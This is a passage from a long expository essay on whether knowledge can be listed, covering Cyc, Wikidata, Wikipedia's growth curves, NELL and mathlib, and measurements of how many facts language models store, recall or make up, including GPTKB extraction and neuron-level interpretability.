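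Cyc's failure to learn gives little evidence about whether its 25 million entries cover most of common sense, which matters for the dispute over whether knowledge can be listed. The entries might cover nearly all of it but go unused because the program can't read. Or they might leave out a great deal that no one has noticed, because nobody outside the project has looked. The convergence that Lenat reported in 1989 would be evidence of coverage, and an independent count of new concepts per article would have tested it with little effort.

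### The defence

Lenat and Marcus wrote their defence in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out. They argue that language models produce plausible answers without reliable knowledge or reasoning behind them. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It had also given a doctor a reference to a nonexistent article. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs, including explaining its answers step by step, naming the source of each fact, revising its beliefs when it learns something new, and knowing what it doesn't know.

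Cyc has advantages on these points. It can print every step of an argument with the origin of each rule, and someone who finds a bad rule can correct it. The Romeo example is weaker now, since current models make far fewer mistakes of that kind. The complaint about sources holds up better. A model can cite a document it has just looked up, but nobody can trace an answer from its parameters back to a list of entries, because no such list exists.

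Lenat and Marcus propose combining Cyc with language models so that each can check the other. They would treat a claim as suspect if a model predicts it but logic finds no argument for it, or if logic derives it but it hardly ever appears in human writing. They also hope that language models can help translate English into Cyc's logic, the step that had held Cyc up for decades. In 1987 Lenat had described a more ambitious role for Cyc, in which it would learn to read once it knew enough. Under the new proposal, it would rely on language models that had learned to read without it.

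Lenat died on August 31, 2023, a month after the paper. Marcus wrote in a tribute, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, that nobody would use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, but that somebody still has to do what Lenat attempted and get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. That goal remains even though Lenat's method failed, but this leaves open how to reach it and whether explicit entries are needed at all.

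Cycorp has outlived its founder and builds specialised systems for customers on top of the store. In 1995 Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary, or whether people could get as far with something simpler that had no common sense, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Thirty years later, *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* quotes him and reports that the project continues and the question is still unsettled. Language models have settled it for reading and conversation, at least, because they do both well without Cyc. It remains open for work in which people need to inspect every step of the reasoning.

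## Wikipedia, Wikidata and Google: whether large entity stores become complete

Cyc's staff wrote down what everybody knows and left out most facts about particular people, places and things. Volunteers and search companies have spent twenty-five years collecting those facts, and their stores are now far larger than Cyc. If people can finish a list of the world's entities, new entries should be getting rare by now.

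### How an entity gets into a store

Names are ambiguous, so a store gives each entity an identifier. Wikidata, the fact store that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, lists the singer Elvis Presley as Q303 and an album of the same name as Q610926. Editors then add statements, each pairing a property with a value. To record that milk is white, they pair P462 (colour) with Q23444 (white) on the page for milk. Freebase, an older store, worked in much the same way. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, 2014) gives the example (Tom Cruise, date_of_birth, 7/3/1962), with the code /m/07r1h in place of the actor's name.

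Some facts, such as a city's population, change over time, so Wikidata lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as the year of a census. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counts 1.62 billion statements on January 1, 2025, about a fifth of them with qualifiers. Editors can also rank statements, which, according to *WiDiff* (2026), lets Wikidata keep facts that used to be true alongside those that still are. But a store that keeps every past population will continue to grow even if nobody adds another city.

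### Volunteers, imports and purchases

The American company Metaweb opened Freebase in 2007, and Google bought the company in 2010. Freebase combined existing databases with contributions from volunteers. It became one of the sources for Google's Knowledge Graph, which has supplied the fact boxes next to search results since 2012. Google said the Knowledge Graph held 500 million things and 3.5 billion facts when it launched, and five billion things and 500 billion facts in 2020. The average number of facts per thing therefore rose from seven to a hundred.

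In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata. Wikidata had started in October 2012 by linking Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages, and began to accept statements a few months later. It now has more than 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Programs imported many of them in bulk from other databases.

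Those imports shaped what Wikidata contains. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, reports that about a third of all items are records of scholarly articles, and *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) puts the scholarly share of the triples at over half. The most used property is "cites work", with more than 313 million uses, so a large part of the store is a list of which papers cite which others.

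Bluerasberry, who works on Wikidata for the University of Virginia and declares an interest in its growth, blames Wikidata's slow growth on its software. Amazon hired the developers of Wikidata's query engine soon after Wikidata adopted it, and the engine has had no major update since 2015. For ten years Wikidata turned away users and large uploads because it lacked the capacity for them. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving the scholarly records to a separate query service, and it plans to replace the engine by the middle of 2027. If Bluerasberry is right, Wikidata's size over the past decade mostly reflects how much its engine could handle, and a slowdown in its growth is not a sign that the world is running out of things to list.

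### Missing facts

A store can have a record for every person and still lack most facts about them. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, measure completeness by comparing a store with an ideal one that contains every true statement in its field. Recall is the share of the ideal store's statements that the actual store contains. Their example store lists Marie Curie's Polish citizenship but not her Russian and French ones, so its recall for her citizenships is one third.

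The calculation works only if somebody can say what the ideal store contains. That is possible for the members of the United Nations or the mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country. It is harder for Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether the list should also include going for walks and eating chocolate. For well-defined sets, researchers can estimate the total without having the full list. Suppose two independent random samples each contain 100 Nobel laureates, and 50 people appear in both. The second sample contains half of the first, so it probably contains about half of all laureates, which puts the total at about 200.

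Razniewski and colleagues chose not to give a real example of an incomplete entry, because whenever they gave one in an earlier paper, readers filled the gap and the example became outdated.

Overall completeness is low. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites Google's finding that 71 per cent of the people in Freebase had no place of birth and 75 per cent had no nationality. According to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Wikidata listed a father for only 2 per cent of its people. That gap would be hard to close, because most of the missing fathers have no entry of their own. Adding them would create millions of new entries, nearly all of them also lacking a father, and the same problem would recur with each generation until the written sources ran out.

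The gaps are also uneven. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) scored Wikidata's entries for oil paintings on measures including how specific the facts are, how many have sources, and how many languages the entry covers. It classed 48 per cent of the Brazilian paintings as thin stubs and none of the French ones. The paper points out that this difference may reflect which museums and books are available to editors as well as what editors care about.

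Gaps matter for reasoning because a program has to decide what a missing fact means. A company can assume that anybody missing from its payroll isn't an employee. Database researchers call treating missing facts as false the closed-world assumption. Large public stores can't use it, because they contain only a small part of what is true. If a program searches such a store to find out whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen, it can only answer "unknown", unless somebody has recorded that her list of citizenships is complete. Recording every false statement as false wouldn't solve this, because there are practically endless numbers of them.

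### Two programs that read the web

Volunteers leave so many gaps that researchers tried to fill them with programs that extract facts from web pages. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes Google's system of the same name, which drew on ordinary text, tables, the layout of web pages, and labels that site owners had added for search engines. Because these sources contain many mistakes, the program gave each extracted triple a probability, based on how clearly and how often the web supported it and how plausible it was given what Freebase already contained.

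One example is the hockey player Barry Richter. Two sentences indirectly suggested that he had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and from these alone the program gave the claim a probability of 0.14. Freebase recorded that he grew up in Madison, and because people often study near home, the probability rose to 0.61. Lenat wanted Cyc to do this on a larger scale, using its stored knowledge to help a program read.

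The Knowledge Vault extracted 1.6 billion triples and gave 271 million of them a probability of at least 90 per cent. About a third of these were not yet in Freebase. But the Knowledge Graph required 99 per cent accuracy, according to Dong's slides. At 90 per cent accuracy, the 271 million triples could include up to 27 million errors, ten times as many as that standard allows. The program had found many new facts, but people would still have had to check them before Google could show them to the public.

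Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in January 2010 and ran it continuously. They gave it a few hundred categories and relations, such as cities and sports teams, with ten to fifteen examples of each. NELL learned phrases that tend to surround the examples, such as "mayor of" before a city. It then used the phrases to find more cities and the new cities to find more phrases.

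After 67 days NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, of which its builders estimated that 74 per cent were correct. The share of new beliefs that were correct fell from about 90 per cent in the first third of the run to 71 per cent in the next third and 57 per cent in the last, because the easy facts came first and mistakes led to more mistakes. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, told *The New York Times*, for example, that NELL had classed internet cookies as baked goods. Because people write about deleting both cookies and files, it then classed files as baked goods too.

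The researchers then began correcting NELL for a few minutes at a time, which helped. Years later the project's website reported that NELL had more than 50 million candidate beliefs, about 2.8 million of them held with high confidence. NELL is the nearest thing to a test of Lenat's crossover point outside Cyc. It added entries by reading faster than its small staff could have typed them, but its accuracy fell over time, whereas Lenat expected a program with more knowledge to read better. His defenders could fairly reply that NELL started with almost no common sense, and that rules like Cyc's about food and computers might have kept it from classing files as baked goods.

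### The curve that levelled off

Wikipedia's growth is the best documented, because anyone can look up its article count for any year. In April 2006 the English edition had 1.1 million articles and was doubling about once a year. The economist John Quiggin noted that extrapolating this trend gave a billion articles in 2016, and went on to explain why no such trend could last (Quiggin (2006), *wikipedia doubling time*). The actual number in January 2016 was about five million.

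By 2010 growth had slowed so much that people made the opposite mistake. Wikipedia's editors fitted a Gompertz curve, named after a nineteenth-century actuary, which rises steeply and then flattens out. With rounded figures, and with t as the number of years since January 2010, the number of articles is

N = 4.38 million ÷ 1.39<sup>k</sup>, where k = 0.68<sup>t</sup>.

At the start k is 1, and the formula gives 3.15 million. Each year k shrinks by 32 per cent, so the divisor approaches 1 and N approaches 4.38 million without passing it.

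| January | Curve | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.15 million | 3.14 million |
| 2011 | 3.50 million | 3.52 million |
| 2012 | 3.76 million | 3.84 million |
| 2014 | 4.08 million | 4.41 million |
| 2016 | 4.24 million | 5.05 million |
| 2026 | 4.38 million | 7.11 million |

The curve assumes that the percentage growth rate keeps falling by about a third every year. It did so at first, from 24 per cent in 2008 to 17 in 2009, 12 in 2010 and 9 in 2011, according to a table in a Wikipedia essay on the site's long-term growth. The rate then fell more slowly, to 8, 7 and 6 per cent, and the article count passed the curve's supposed maximum before the end of 2013. The count passed seven million in May 2025 and stood at about 7.27 million in November 2026.

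The figure of 4.38 million subjects was inferred from the slowdown, on the assumption that growth slows because subjects are running out. Stolfi (2009), in *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth*, rejected that assumption. The number of new articles had doubled every ten and a half months until 2005, and from 2006 it began to halve every four and a half years. A gradual shortage of subjects would not cause such an abrupt reversal. Stolfi thought that some change in Wikipedia's rules or software had made writing articles harder and driven editors away.

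His own forecast was also wrong. At the start of 2009 the English edition had 2.68 million articles and was gaining about 1,320 a day, a rate he took to be falling by 0.0407 per cent daily. If that decline continued for ever, the edition would gain another 3.24 million articles (1,320 ÷ 0.000407) and level off at about 5.9 million. (The paper's abstract gives a little over eight million.) His rate of decline implied about 115 new articles a day by 2025. There were actually 498, slightly more than in 2024.

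Stolfi was probably right about the cause, since he listed rivers, companies, species and books as fields where a million articles were missing, and editors have been writing some of them ever since. But he wrongly assumed that editors would keep leaving at the same rate.

The best forecast was a straight line, which has no limit. In June 2012 an editor added an extra term to the Gompertz curve to make it fit the latest counts. Another editor, HenkvD, remarked on Wikipedia's discussion page that the result was more or less a straight line, with about 20,000 new articles a month. Extending that line from the four million articles of mid-2012 to November 2026 gives about 7.4 million, 2 per cent more than the actual count.

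### Why there was no limit to find

Every year brings new subjects, such as elections, films, athletes and disasters, so a complete encyclopedia would be out of date within a day. According to the essay on long-term growth, coverage of these subjects can never become saturated, although its growth can settle at a steady amount each year.

Other subjects had always existed, but nobody had thought of writing about them. Editors often link to subjects that have no article yet, and Wikipedia shows these links in red. Someone then writes the missing article, which contains red links of its own. The Signpost's *Growth study* (2008) describes research that found that new articles depend heavily on these links, so writing articles can lengthen the list of articles still to write.

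The largest reserve is minor entities that already have entries in some database. The same essay mentions about ten million chemicals that chemists have described, millions of species, and catalogues of millions of stars. A program can turn such a list into articles almost at once. In October 2002 one program created about 33,000 articles on American towns and cities in eight days, when the whole English edition had fewer than 100,000. The linguist Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot created many more. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report that it made the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, the second largest, with 6.1 million articles in January 2025 and relatively few active users. That total mostly reflects the size of the databases Lsjbot copied from and very little of what speakers of Cebuano know.

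Editors decide whether such entries count. Wikipedia requires a subject to be notable, which roughly means that independent sources have written about it in some depth. In late 2011 someone created about 5,000 articles on minor astronomical objects, and editors responded with a new guideline that allowed them to delete or merge such articles. A looser rule would have allowed articles on millions of stars. The limit that the curves were meant to estimate therefore depended partly on decisions that editors had not yet made.

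For the same reason, Emijrp's estimate of 104 million subjects that deserve articles can't be treated as the number at which Wikipedia would be complete. Even if the estimate were right and never rose, the English edition would need more than five centuries to reach it at its 2025 pace. The Wikipedian's *Wikipedia at Seven Million Articles* (2025) projects the eight-millionth article in 2031 and the ten-millionth in 2047.

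### Lists that work

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 10,000 subjects that every edition should cover. In January 2026 the Catalan edition was the only one with an article on all of them, according to Catalan News' *Catalan Wikipedia punches above its weight as online encyclopedia turns 25* (2026). It could complete the list because the number of subjects was fixed in advance.

Specialised stores do well for a related reason, although few are complete. Wolfram Alpha, which Stephen Wolfram's company launched in 2009, answers questions about science, geography, finance and much else. The company says it contains more than ten trillion pieces of data and over 50,000 types of algorithms and models. Staff choose and check the sources, and the program calculates most answers when somebody asks. To find the distance from Earth to Mars tonight, it needs a model of the two orbits and today's date,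 because no table could list the distance at every possible moment.

SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts that hospitals use to code patients' records. Its editors define many concepts by their relations to others. For example, they define viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus. Clinicians can also combine concepts to describe a case that has no code of its own, which makes SNOMED CT a modest, working version of Leibniz's alphabet of thoughts. An international organisation decides which concepts to include and publishes regular updates.

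The strictest case is mathlib, the shared library of the proof checker Lean. A contributor writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. In May 2025 mathlib had more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions, and it has grown since. People don't have to check the proofs, but they still have to check that each definition means what its author intended. Later proofs can use each theorem as a step.

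AI systems have made such a library much more valuable. A model will propose some wrong proofs, but Lean rejects them without any human effort, so the model can try thousands of times. Several of the AI-written proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026 came with a version that Lean had checked. Proofs in Lean usually start from mathlib, so a model doesn't have to establish the calculus or algebra it needs. This is the combination Lenat and Marcus hoped for, in which a trained model makes suggestions and a store of explicit statements catches mistakes.

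These fields have ways of settling whether an entry belongs and whether it is right. Astronomers can compare an orbit with observations, a committee rules on a diagnosis, and Lean checks a proof. The entries also support calculation or reasoning, so a modest store can be used to answer far more questions than it has entries. Everyday knowledge mostly lacks such checks. Nobody can rule on whether eating chocolate was one of Einstein's hobbies, and NELL had no check to keep it from classifying files as baked goods.

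Even so, mathlib will never be complete, because there will always be more theorems to prove. It also doesn't record which theorems are worth proving, something mathematicians learn from one another.

### What the stores delivered

The large stores turned out to be very useful. Weikum, Dong and colleagues call them "a key asset for search engines" in *Machine Knowledge* (2021), and Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have drawn on Wikidata. Wikipedia also became important to AI as text for training language models, and for that purpose it hardly mattered that it was unfinished. Researchers can now extract facts from these models to fill large entity stores.

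None of these stores showed general ability. Google's holds 500 billion facts, twenty thousand times as many as Cyc's 25 million entries. The search engine can use those facts to give a politician's age, but it could not use them to plan McCarthy's birthday party with a horse. This is evidence against any forecast that measures progress towards general AI by the number of stored facts. It is weaker evidence against Lenat, because the stores contain almost entirely facts about individual things and very few rules of the kind he thought essential, such as that people love their children or that a frightened child may not want a ride.

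## How much a trained model knows, and whether its knowledge can be listed

A trained model has a fixed size because its builders set the number of parameters before training starts, whereas Wikipedia and Wikidata can always take another entry. If a model has W parameters and each takes up b bits, it has at most 2<sup>bW</sup> possible settings. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this limit to work out how small a model can be and still hold any given set of facts. Suppose the facts are the answers to a million questions, each with 1,024 possible answers. There are 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> ways to answer all the questions, and a model that can learn any of them needs a separate setting for each. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs at least 1.25 million parameters.

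What a model can know therefore has a limit, though a very high one. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the number of possible settings has about 4.8 trillion digits. By coincidence, that is nearly as long as the number Leibniz reached before he rounded it up.

### How facts get into the parameters

Language models start with random parameters and learn by predicting the next word. After each prediction, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely. If "Paris is the capital of" comes before "France" thousands of times, the small shifts add up, and the model ends up giving "France" a high probability. A fact that appears once shifts the parameters only once, and training on other subjects can easily undo that shift.

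A few subjects come up constantly on the web and most hardly ever do, so a model learns facts down to some level of obscurity and misses nearly everything below it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes how Li and some colleagues routinely asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at Li's university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

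Li turned the habit into a test of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li set the levels by putting every question to six reference models of increasing size and noting the smallest one that answered correctly. Many questions ask for the year in which a museum or university was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one checkable detail of their work. Li left out any question whose answer a model could work out by a rule.

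Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. Release date made no detectable difference, although newer models reason far better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training methods can pack reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for a fact such as a founding year. Somebody who knows that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine bits of information to identify the year.

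At a tenfold increase in size for every 16 points, a model that scores 75 per cent would have to grow more than thirtyfold to reach 100, and Li could still add an eighth level to the test after that. The best models get only 22 to 28 per cent on the seventh level, and some of their correct answers are lucky guesses. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably identify researchers whose work has been cited only 10 to 50 times.

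### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need to know exactly how much information they gave it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; this is Yuanzhi Li, a different researcher) therefore invented the facts. They wrote biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people and trained models from scratch on nothing else. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program picked the birth date from 67,200 possibilities (about 16 bits) and the university from 300 (about 8 bits). With the other items and a pronoun, the facts about each person total about 48 bits, not counting the name. The place of work is an implied fact that adds no bits, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

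Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated the fewest bits any system would need to match a model's score, and divided by the number of parameters. They got about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. The models could also answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", so they had not just memorised sentences.

That figure required showing the models each fact a thousand times. With a hundred exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts junk text to one part biography, models shown each fact a hundred times stored only a twentieth as much useful material. Putting a special marker in front of every biography reduced the loss to half. On the web, an address such as wikipedia.org could serve as the marker.

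Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random, meaningless sequences of 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. They then calculated how small each sequence became when compressed using the model's predictions, as in the Hutter Prize. If a sequence shrinks from 704 bits to 100, the model holds 604 bits of it. The models memorised small collections completely. With larger collections, the total memorised rose to a ceiling, which was about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters. The ceiling averaged 3.5 bits per parameter, or 3.8 when each parameter was stored with twice as many bits.

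When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. Cyc's staff did something similar by hand when they replaced fifty million statements about pairs of animals with one rule and a taxonomic tree.

Newer measurements widen the range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that engineers attach to a finished model, and reports at least 2.0 bits per parameter on one model. The figure evidently depends on the model's design, the training material and the length of training. A forecaster who needs one number can use 2 and expect an error of about a factor of two.

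### Fourteen times Turing's figure

A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, can store 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is fourteen times the 10<sup>9</sup> bits that Turing thought a machine would need for the imitation game. It would be about six times at the lowest measured rate and about twenty-seven times at the highest. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, could store more than three thousand times Turing's figure.

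Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits exceed all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which is less than 0.7 bits for each of their roughly 20.5 billion words. The best Hutter Prize entry compresses its sample of Wikipedia to about five bits a word, assuming six characters per word. The estimate therefore holds only if nearly nine tenths of those five bits record wording and formatting rather than facts. That may be right, but nobody has measured it.

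The calculation gives a model's capacity for facts, but several things keep a real model from filling it. Some of that capacity goes to grammar, vocabulary and skills such as reasoning, and rare facts take up more of it than common ones. Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, at 60 bits each, should fit into about 50 billion parameters at 2 bits each. But Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, twenty times as many, to memorise Wikidata in a hundred passes through it.

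A count of bits also doesn't distinguish between parts of knowledge that people expect to go together, such as using a word and being able to define it. Engineers often shrink models by rounding each parameter to fewer digits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that severely rounded small models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

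### Not knowing and guessing

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two about where Oasis first played and two about which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

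GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of the time, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before answering, they failed on 25 to 33 per cent. Questions in the reverse direction were especially hard, but no harder than the others when the models could pick the answer from a list. With thinking, models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly.

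This seems to contradict Li, whose test shows large models missing a great deal, but the difference is mostly in the questions. Wikipedia is in every model's training text, and other websites repeat much of it, so its facts are common by Li's standard. Li also found that thinking helped most at the middle levels and not at all on the most obscure facts, as one would expect if models had never stored them. So models now miss common facts mainly because they fail to recall them, while they still miss rare facts mainly because they never stored them.

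A model that lacks an answer can decline to give one or make one up. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second gives wrong answers to 30 and declines 10. The two have equal knowledge, but the second will mislead anyone relying on it 30 times. The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure knowledge separately from the tendency to make up answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining, which is 0 for the first model and 75 per cent for the second. A net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives 60 and 30.

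Artificial Analysis had a language model write the original benchmark's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They covered business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. It also explained that recall matters even for models that can search the web. For example, somebody who asks about "MCP" in software nearly always means the Model Context Protocol, and a model that doesn't know this will search for the wrong thing.

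In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy and fixed faulty ones, which lowered most models' scores. The best accuracy still rose, from the 57 per cent that Artificial Analysis listed for GPT-5.5 on the old questions to 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 got this score at its highest effort setting and 77 per cent two settings lower, so extra thinking adds only a little. Models do about equally well on the published and private questions, which suggests that they haven't simply memorised the test.

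Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67, which is its 79 correct answers per hundred questions minus about 12 wrong ones. It declined or partly answered the other 9, so more than half of its failures were wrong answers. This share, the hallucination rate, is only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting. The third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. A low rate therefore shows that a model tends to decline instead of answering wrongly, which even a model that knows very little can do.

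Caution can also make a model look less knowledgeable. Li's test gives no credit for declining to answer, and Claude Opus's score fell from 71 per cent in version 4.5 to 62 per cent in version 4.8. Li attributes the fall mainly to the later versions declining more often.

### Asking a model for its list

If a model holds millions of facts, it may be possible to extract and list them. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues showed that language models could serve as knowledge bases without anyone having entered facts into them. They also found that a model's answers depend on how the question is worded. This makes a complete list hard to compile, because a fact may be missing only because the question was badly worded.

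The GPTKB project, led from Dresden, makes the list by having the model supply its own questions. The steps, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) sets them out, are:

1. Pick any entity to start with. The first run started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. Ask the model for everything it knows about that entity, as triples.
3. Have the model pick out the named entities among the values, such as a university where Bush worked.
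4. Ask about each of these in turn, and repeat.
5. Merge duplicate entries and relations.

The first run used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. In 27 hours it produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities for $3,500, or about 29,000 facts per dollar. By Liu's totals, Cyc cost nearly $7 per assertion, though staff checked every assertion and many are general rules. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* and got about 100 million triples for $14,000. A later version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), distinguishes entities with the same name during the run and has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

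Today's models have room for far more than these lists contain. At 60 bits each, 101 million triples come to about 6 billion bits, which 3 billion parameters could hold. The project's first paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), accordingly treats its results as a lower bound. Calderon and colleagues' findings suggest one reason the lists fall short. A model that mentions the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis may not mention Oasis when asked about the club. The method also moves from one named entity to the next, so it misses most of what Cyc's staff wrote down, such as that horses have heads and barns do not.

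The lists contain errors as well as gaps. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that builds such a list from any model on any topic, deliberately keeps false statements because it is meant to show what a model treats as true. Somebody has to check the entries against outside evidence to learn which are correct, and the same kind of checking kept most of the Knowledge Vault's finds out of Google's results. An error rate for one model wouldn't carry over to another, because models differ so much in how readily they guess. If a tenth of the entries in the first GPTKB run were wrong, it would contain ten million errors.

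The researchers stopped the GPT-4o-mini run ten steps away from Vannevar Bush, before it ran out of new entities. To reach 2.9 million entities in ten steps, each entity has to lead to a little over four new ones on average, and an eleventh step at that rate would have added another nine million. The rate must fall eventually, because answers will name more and more entities that are already on the list. But Wikipedia's red links kept producing new subjects for twenty-five years, and a model can also invent names, which Wikipedia's editors are not supposed to do.

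If a model makes up a colleague for an obscure professor, the program will query the model about the colleague, and the model may then make up a university for the colleague. A run can therefore continue after the model's knowledge has run out. If the model reliably answered "I don't know" when it had no answer, the run would end once the program had queried every entity that the model could connect to the first. The length of the list therefore depends on how the model answers when it doesn't know something, as well as on what it knows.

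### Counting concepts inside the network

Researchers can look inside a model instead of questioning it. Much of a language model consists of neurons, units that each produce one number for every piece of text the model reads. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which is the usual reason for thinking that neurons don't each stand for one concept (Anthropic, 2023). For example, a well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A list of a model's neurons is therefore probably not a list of its concepts.

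The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first one's activity. It converts that activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once, and is trained to rebuild the original activity from them. Researchers then name each feature after looking at the passages that activate it. According to the blog post *i am the golden gate bridge*, Anthropic had used this method to find millions of concepts in its model Claude Sonnet by 2024, including one for the bridge.

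A few million features is close to the estimates Minsky, Lenat and Feigenbaum gave for the size of a person's knowledge, but researchers choose the number of features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* calls this number a "knob". A small set of features gives a coarse view, and a larger set splits the same concepts more finely. Lenat had called the number of concepts in Cyc a red herring for much the same reason.

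The features also miss a lot. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing a model's own activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on what the features leave out, and nobody has a list of it.

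In 2026 several groups returned to studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as autoencoder features do. In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

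Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons branch out during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The estimate depends on how concepts are counted. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one concept or three. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

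His colleagues' measurements support part of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron outputs in another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge that read a description could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

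These results make listing a model's concepts look more feasible than it did in 2023, but the length of the list isn't fixed. When Cammarata trained image networks of different sizes, a small one had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to his essay, reports tests of 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each piece of text, but a larger number in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So a description of what a model is doing at any moment gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

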